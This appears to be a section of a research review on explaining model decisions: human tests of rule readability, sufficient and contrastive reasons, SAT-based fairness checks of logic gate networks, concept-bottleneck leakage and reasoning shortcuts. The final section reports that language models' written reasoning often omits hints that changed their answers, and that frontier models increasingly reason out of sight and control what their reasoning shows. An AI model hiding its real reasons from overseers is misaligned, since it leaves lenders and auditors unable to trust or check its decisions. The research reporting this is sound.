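Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested people on rules. They wrote the rules by hand and made them about recommending meals or medicines to invented aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367, excluding most of the others because they had failed the practice questions.

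Lage and colleagues found that each extra line in a set of rules added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. In lending, for example, one line might define "at risk" as late payment or high debt, and later rules would refer to people at risk. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the concept out in full than when they named it and defined it separately. This could matter for gate networks, where many intermediate results feed into later gates. A list of longer IF-THEN rules might be quicker to use than a diagram of small gates, although the study didn't test diagrams.

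Participants were also less accurate, and usually slower, at judging whether changing one fact would change the outcome than at working out the outcome itself. Refused applicants face the harder task when they want to know what to do differently, because they need to know which changes would alter the decision.

More complicated rules did not clearly lead to more mistakes, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the longest rule sets had only ten lines. People might do much worse with dozens of long rules.

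Being able to apply a model's logic is also different from being able to state it. In the 2026 experiment *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants predicted an AI's output for series of measurements over time. Among those who received fully correct explanations, 23 were right at least 80% of the time, but only 12 of the 23 could state the AI's rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. When the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy. Part of the mismatch may be because it is hard to put a rule about unfamiliar data into a few sentences. A loan officer could have the same difficulty explaining a decision to an applicant.

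None of these experiments used a logic network, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested one on users. There is good evidence that people can work with short sets of rules, but it is still unknown whether they can work with the rules that logic networks learn.

### Is a readable recommendation enough?

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that a recommendation with an explanation is a poor form of decision support, however good the explanation. He imagines one friend who always tells you the right answer and then defends it, and another who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Most AI tools work like the first friend. Some people distrust the tool and ignore it even when it is right, while others fixate on its answer and accept it even when it is wrong.

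Many people don't engage with a model's reasons even when they can read them. Miller cites experiments in which most participants paid little attention to explanations, and others in which people became more confident after reading explanations that contained no useful information. He acknowledges that some studies have found benefits.

His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, is to show evidence for and against each option and let the person decide. The cirrhosis network could be adapted for this fairly easily. The software could list the rules that apply for each of the three classes, instead of reporting the class with the highest total, and the doctor could judge which rules make sense for the patient.

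The proposal is plausible, but Miller offers it as a position to investigate, and the evidence he cites for related ideas is mixed. In one set of experiments, requiring people to decide before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced their reliance on bad advice but didn't significantly improve their overall performance, and they disliked it. Miller also limits the idea to fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. That might include a hospital team's choice of treatment, but hardly a lender's decisions on thousands of applications a day.

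### Which reasons can a lender give?

A lender needs reasons for particular decisions more than an overview of its model. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) define two kinds of reason. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed while everything else stayed the same.

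We can work both out for the applicant with a late payment, high debt and no savings (L=1, D=1, S=0), using the rule "refuse if (L or D) and not S":

| Features | If we fix only these, is refusal certain? | If we change only these, can the lender approve? |
|---|---|---|
| L | no | no |
| D | no | no |
| S | no | yes |
| L and D | no | yes |
| L and S | yes | yes, but S is enough |
| D and S | yes | yes, but S is enough |

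The sufficient reasons are "late payment, no savings" and "high debt, no savings". The contrastive reasons are savings alone, or late payment and debt together.

The two lists determine each other. To reverse the refusal, the applicant has to change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, so each contrastive reason must include a feature from every sufficient reason. S appears in both sufficient reasons, so changing it is enough. Without changing S, the applicant has to change L for the first and D for the second. Each sufficient reason must likewise include a feature from every contrastive reason, so software that has found all the reasons of one kind can calculate the other.

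Copying out the rule that applied is not a safe substitute for this calculation. Suppose the lender stores its rule as a decision tree that checks for late payments first. An applicant could then reach a refusal through the path "no late payments, high debt, no savings". Printing that path would list a clean payment record among the grounds for refusal, when the real reason is only "high debt, no savings".

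Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a similar example, in which a rule with four conditions applies but two of them are enough. More generally, Marques-Silva (2022) writes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that models people call interpretable can give explanations with arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. He concludes that these models need formal explanations too.

### How hard are the reasons to compute?

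In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard it is to answer such questions about different models with yes/no features. "Fast" below means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Decision diagrams here include decision trees.

| Task | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
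|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that reverse a decision | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check whether some facts guarantee a decision | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest set of facts that does | NP-complete | fast | harder still |
| Count the approvals among all cases that share some facts | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

As with verifying ReLU networks, no known method is fast in every case for the tasks not marked "fast". For the coNP tasks, the counterpart of the NP ones, a single counterexample is quick to check, but ruling out every counterexample may take a long time. The #P tasks require counting solutions rather than finding one.

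Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By that standard, trees and single neurons are more interpretable than multilayer networks, which matches most people's intuitions, but neither of these two is more interpretable than the other on every question. They don't claim that this is the right definition, since most definitions of interpretability concern what humans can understand.

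IF-THEN rules that are easy to read one at a time can be hard to analyze as a list. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that for an ordered list of rules, where the first rule that applies decides, finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The difficulty comes from the same kind of logic puzzle that makes ReLU networks hard to verify, in which every clause must hold. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are false and c is true, so it becomes the rule "IF not a AND not b AND c, THEN refuse". Every other clause is converted the same way, and the list ends with "otherwise, lend". Some applicant will get a loan exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so it may be very hard to tell whether the list ever leads to a loan.

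A related problem with the OR-of-ANDs form that Neural Logic Networks learn is that some patterns appear only when several rules are read together. For example, if one rule refuses people with a late payment and no savings, and another refuses people with no late payment and no savings, then everyone without savings is refused. With hundreds of rules, a reader may have to consider many of them together to find such a pattern.

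These are worst cases, and real models are often much easier. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, or proves that none exist. Marques-Silva notes that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. For rule lists like those used in practice, he and Ignatiev found that a solver was very efficient and could usually list every reason for a decision. The lender's software could then supply exact reasons for a refusal without anyone reading the model.

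### What can a fairness reviewer or a safety assessor learn from a formula?

A fairness reviewer who reads the formula "no home, so refuse" can immediately see that the model uses home ownership, and may recognise it as a proxy. But the formula doesn't show whether using home ownership is justified.

A protected trait can appear in a formula without affecting any decision. For example, "(debt and woman) or (debt and not woman)" mentions sex but is equivalent to "debt". A reviewer can simplify a short formula by hand, but software has to check whether the trait ever changes a decision in a long one.

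Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, did this for gate networks with a SAT solver:

1. They translate each gate into clauses. For a gate h that computes "L or D", the clauses are "h or not L", "h or not D" and "L or D or not h". All three hold only when h has the right value.
2. They make a second copy of the network for a second person.
3. They add clauses requiring that the two people differ in the protected trait, match in everything else and receive different predictions.
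4. They run the solver. If it finds a solution, that solution is a pair of people whom the network treats differently because of the trait. If it proves that there is no solution, no such pair can exist.

If D in the lending rule marked a protected trait, the solver would find two people with no late payments and no savings, only one of whom gets the loan.

Kresse and colleagues look for such pairs only when the network is confident. They measure confidence as the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. If 90 gates for refusing a loan and 30 for granting it are on, confidence in the refusal is 75%. The solver searches for the lowest confidence threshold above which the protected trait never reverses a prediction. Below that threshold there is no guarantee, so someone whose case is close may still be refused a loan because of the trait.

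Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on five datasets with seven to 16 features. Each check took less than ten seconds for one of the largest COMPAS networks and one of the smallest German credit networks. Finding the threshold took longer because it requires a series of checks. When the protected trait was ethnicity, the search finished within eight hours for every network except the German credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. German credit was the only dataset about lending, and the searches on its larger networks probably didn't finish in time partly because it had the most features.

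More accurate networks can be slower to verify. On census data, enlarging only the earlier layers gave 82.6% accuracy and barely affected the solver's time. Enlarging only the output layer gave 83.4% accuracy, but verification took much longer, probably because the solver had to track more votes.

For a safety assessor, the more useful check is robustness, meaning that small changes in the numerical features never change a confident prediction. The same method can check this by comparing two cases that differ slightly in their numbers instead of in a protected trait. But the resulting guarantee can be true and still apply to no inputs. When Kresse and colleagues allowed changes of four or five steps in each numerical feature of the census data, the solver returned confidence thresholds that no possible input could reach.

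It isn't clear how much easier logic networks are to verify than ordinary ones. Kresse and colleagues left out a direct comparison with the closest earlier method because they couldn't reproduce its running times. They point instead to a 2023 study of ordinary networks with similar accuracy on the census and German credit data. In that study, every check either found an unfair pair or ran out of time, so none proved a network fair. With a straightforward encoding, only one of those networks could be verified within three days.

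## Does logical structure help with images and text?

The rules that a logic network learns from loan records are readable partly because the inputs have names, whereas a photograph supplies only pixels. "IF the pixel in row 9, column 14 is bright AND the pixel in row 20, column 3 is dark, THEN sparrow" is an exact rule, but nobody could tell whether it is sensible. If the bird moves slightly to the left, the same two pixels show something else. Language models split text into fragments of words, which mean a little more than pixels, but the rule "IF 'late' AND 'payment', THEN refuse" would still refuse an applicant who writes "I have never made a late payment".

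### Logic gates that slide across an image

Convolutional networks cope with movement by applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, did this with logic gates. Each unit is a small tree of gates whose inputs come from random places within a small window. With four inputs, the tree is:

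output = f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄))

Training picks the three gates as it does in other gate networks, and the software applies the same tree at every position. An OR over neighbouring positions then gives 1 if the pattern occurs at any of them.

The researchers tested the design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, such as birds and trucks:

| Network | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
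| Earlier design with random wiring | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Convolutional, medium | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| Convolutional, base | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| Convolutional, largest | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

The largest network matched the accuracy of an earlier efficient design with 29 times as many gates, but ordinary image networks had passed 95% accuracy years before. A person reading one gate per second without a break would need almost two years to read the whole network.

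Researchers build these networks for speed. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, turned a network of 72,000 gates into a chip layout. In simulation, the chip classifies 41.8 million handwritten digits a second with about 97% accuracy.

Gate networks have also proved difficult to scale up. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that adding more trees to each layer soon stopped improving accuracy because the trees became more alike. They then used a small logic circuit to choose which group of gates to apply to each image. Accuracy rose from 68.56% to 70.28% on CIFAR-10, and from 10.55% to 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their training set-up differs from the 2024 one, so the CIFAR-10 figures aren't comparable. Adding layers still didn't help, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that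 gate networks are less accurate than conventional image networks.

### Rules about named concepts

The usual remedy for unreadable inputs is a concept bottleneck. A network first predicts named concepts, such as "spotted wing", and a second step produces the decision using only those concepts. Researchers mostly test this approach on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species labeled with visual attributes.

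Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, put logic gates between the concepts and the species. Each gate takes two concepts, and a weighted sum of the gates' outputs gives each species its score. One gate for the Grasshopper Sparrow computes "primary colour grey XOR belly olive". Suppose the first network gives a photo 0.9 for grey and 0.2 for an olive belly. The gate's relaxed output is:

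0.9 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.74

A birdwatcher can check both concepts against the photo. If the belly is olive, they can change 0.2 to 1. The gate's output then falls to 0.1, which removes most of its support for the sparrow.

Some of the rules are easy to misread. A gate for the Ringed Kingfisher computes "spotted wings imply black upper parts". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every bird without spotted wings also satisfies this rule. Vemuri and colleagues also found that pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so a pair's presence in the network doesn't show that the two concepts belong together.

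The logic version reached 81.1% accuracy on CUB, compared with 75.2% for a plain weighted sum of concepts and 63.6% for a bottleneck with strictly true/false concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.7% for an unrestricted network in separate tests, so using logic over concepts seems to reduce accuracy very little. Two other methods that learn rules over concepts did far worse in those tests, at 19.8% and about 0.5%. Random guessing among CUB's 200 species would also score 0.5%, which suggests that the second method failed to train, rather than that no good rules exist.

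When Vemuri and colleagues trained their logic layer on the true concept labels instead of an image network's guesses, it reached only 64%, compared with 81.1%. A network's guesses about a bird's colours shouldn't identify the species better than the true colours do, unless the guesses contain other information.

### What else is in a concept score?

Researchers call this problem leakage. Suppose two species both have grey backs, so the true value of "grey back" is 1 for both. If the network scores one species 0.7 and the other 0.9, the next step can use the difference to tell them apart. The explanation would then be "grey back", even though that is true of both species. In an X-ray model, the score for "cloudy patch" could similarly depend on which hospital took the image, and the rules would then rely on the same shortcut that the pneumonia network seems to have used.

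Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the true concept labels for each photo. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while concept models commonly score above 70%. Its score is well below Vemuri and colleagues' 64%, perhaps because the two teams prepared the labels differently. The 37.5% is a rough guide rather than an upper limit, since only one person labelled each photo and yes/no labels leave out shades of colour.

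Part of the problem is that researchers usually give every photo of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, even if the wing is out of sight. A network can then get the concepts right by recognising the species, without detecting the features themselves. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy of a simple classifier using those scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for wings, bodies and tails depended largely on the bird's head. In another popular design, blurring the relevant body part lowered a concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. An explanation from that model that lists "olive belly" would therefore reveal little about what the network had used.

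The obvious fix is to round every score to true or false. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared several bottlenecks of each kind with an unrestricted network:

| Dataset | Graded concepts | True/false concepts | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70–74% | 72–73% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 80–83% | 52–70% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 71–75% | 9–10% | 77% |

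PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model that receives the true concepts gets about 12% right. Most of the graded models' accuracy on this dataset must therefore come from information that the concept names don't describe. The true/false models hardly leaked at all by Alshami and colleagues' measure, and their accuracy is low because the 40 concepts do little to distinguish the classes.

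Rounding doesn't solve the problem on the bird photos. If every photo of a species has the same labels, the pattern of 112 yes/no answers can identify the species by itself. Saralajew and colleagues found that rounding one such model's scores barely changed how well they predicted species (69.7% before, 69.5% after). A measure that compares each score with its training label may not detect this, because the labels already reveal the species.

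Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that confining the final step to the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be harmless when the concepts are incomplete. A bird guide could reasonably accept leakage in exchange for accuracy, but a lender that owes an applicant specific reasons can't cite a concept whose score partly reflects other information.

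Newer designs reduce leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that lowered leakage on all three image datasets tested. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the classes, and then retraining the model. If the retrained model still predicts the classes well, it must be getting the information another way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a design that learns its concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

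### What if the network swaps two concepts?

Labelling concepts is expensive, so developers often write the rules themselves and train the network only on the final answers. The network can then satisfy every rule while giving the concepts the wrong meaning, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Imagine that a lender trains a network to read late payments (L), high debt (D) and savings (S) from scanned bank statements. The three values go into the fixed rule "refuse if (L or D) and not S", and training rewards the network only when the decision is right. Here is a network that has swapped L and D:

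| True features | Network's output | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | refuse nobody: lend | yes |
| late payment | high debt | refuse | yes |
| high debt | late payment | refuse | yes |
| late payment, high debt | high debt, late payment | refuse | yes |
| savings, with or without the others | savings, with the others swapped | lend | yes |

Every decision is correct, so more past decisions of the same kind would never reveal the swap. But an applicant with a late payment would receive a notice giving high debt as the reason. If the lender later decided to ignore late payments, it would ignore high debt instead.

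Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that such networks can be highly accurate, and worked out how to count the shortcuts. For each combination of true features, the network may output any combination that leads to the same decision. Three of the eight combinations here lead to refusal and five to a loan, so the number of assignments that keep every decision right is:

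3³ × 5⁵ = 84,375

Only one of the 84,375 assignments is the intended reading, so the other 84,374 are shortcuts. This count assumes the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment. If separate networks read each feature from a separate document, and no document reveals the other features, the number of shortcuts falls to zero, because the decisions all come out right only if each network reads its own feature correctly.

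The same thing can happen in driving. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) describes a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. If the same network drove an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Formal verification wouldn't help, because a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrians" would really be about red lights.

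Labelling the concepts removed every shortcut in experiments with handwritten digits and simple artificial scenes. On real driving images, researchers have tried four remedies, including concept labels, but none removed every shortcut. Some remedies depend on the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, such as the identical roles of L and D in the lending rule. The lender could break this symmetry by also training the network on credit limits that depend on debt alone.

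Another approach tries to reveal the remaining shortcuts. The developer trains five to ten networks in a way that favours different meanings for the same concepts. If the networks all get the decisions right but differ on which applicants have late payments, the lender knows not to trust that concept and can spend its labelling budget on it.

When a network learns the rules as well as the concepts, as in Vemuri and colleagues' design, it can get both wrong at once. Even with concept labels, according to the overview, the network may learn accurate concepts but the wrong rules.

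### Can a language model supply the features?

A lender could use a language model instead of training a network to learn what "late payment" means. The model would answer three fixed questions about late payments, debt and savings from an applicant's letter, quoting a sentence from the letter for each answer. The written rule would then determine the decision from those answers. A hospital could extract symptoms from clinical notes in the same way, and an employer could extract qualifications from CVs.

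This avoids some of the problems with bird photos. Three yes/no answers allow little leakage, and if nobody trains the language model on loan decisions, those decisions can't change the meaning of "late payment". The rule also gives the lender an exact reason for each refusal, assuming the answers are right.

The model could infer an applicant's savings from their job or name. Even if it quotes the applicant's letter, the quotation doesn't prove that its answer depended on that passage. The lender could change the name in a letter and see whether any answer changes. It could also have staff answer the same questions for a sample of applicants and compare their answers with the model's. US banks would have to work out much of this testing themselves, since the 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

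Marconato and colleagues think training on vast amounts of data may give such models good concepts in some domains, but they cite 2025 experiments in which models that handle both images and text failed to identify basic visual concepts. They also describe how Stein and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to produce both the concepts for a task and a program to reason with them. The models could reach accurate answers using concepts that didn't match the input, much like the network that swapped L and D. None of these experiments concerned lending, hiring or medicine, so they don't show how often a wrong answer would change a lending decision or a diagnosis.

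### Can the model's own reasons replace the rules?

A lender could skip the rules, let the language model decide and ask it for an explanation. The explanation would be easy to read but might leave out what changed the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

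Those models are now old, but newer ones pose a further problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A loan decision is much easier than the problems in such tests, so a model may not need written reasoning to make one. If the model gives a late payment as its reason for refusing a loan, the lender can remove the late payment from the application and run the model again. A changed decision would confirm only that the late payment mattered, and the applicant's race or sex could have mattered too.
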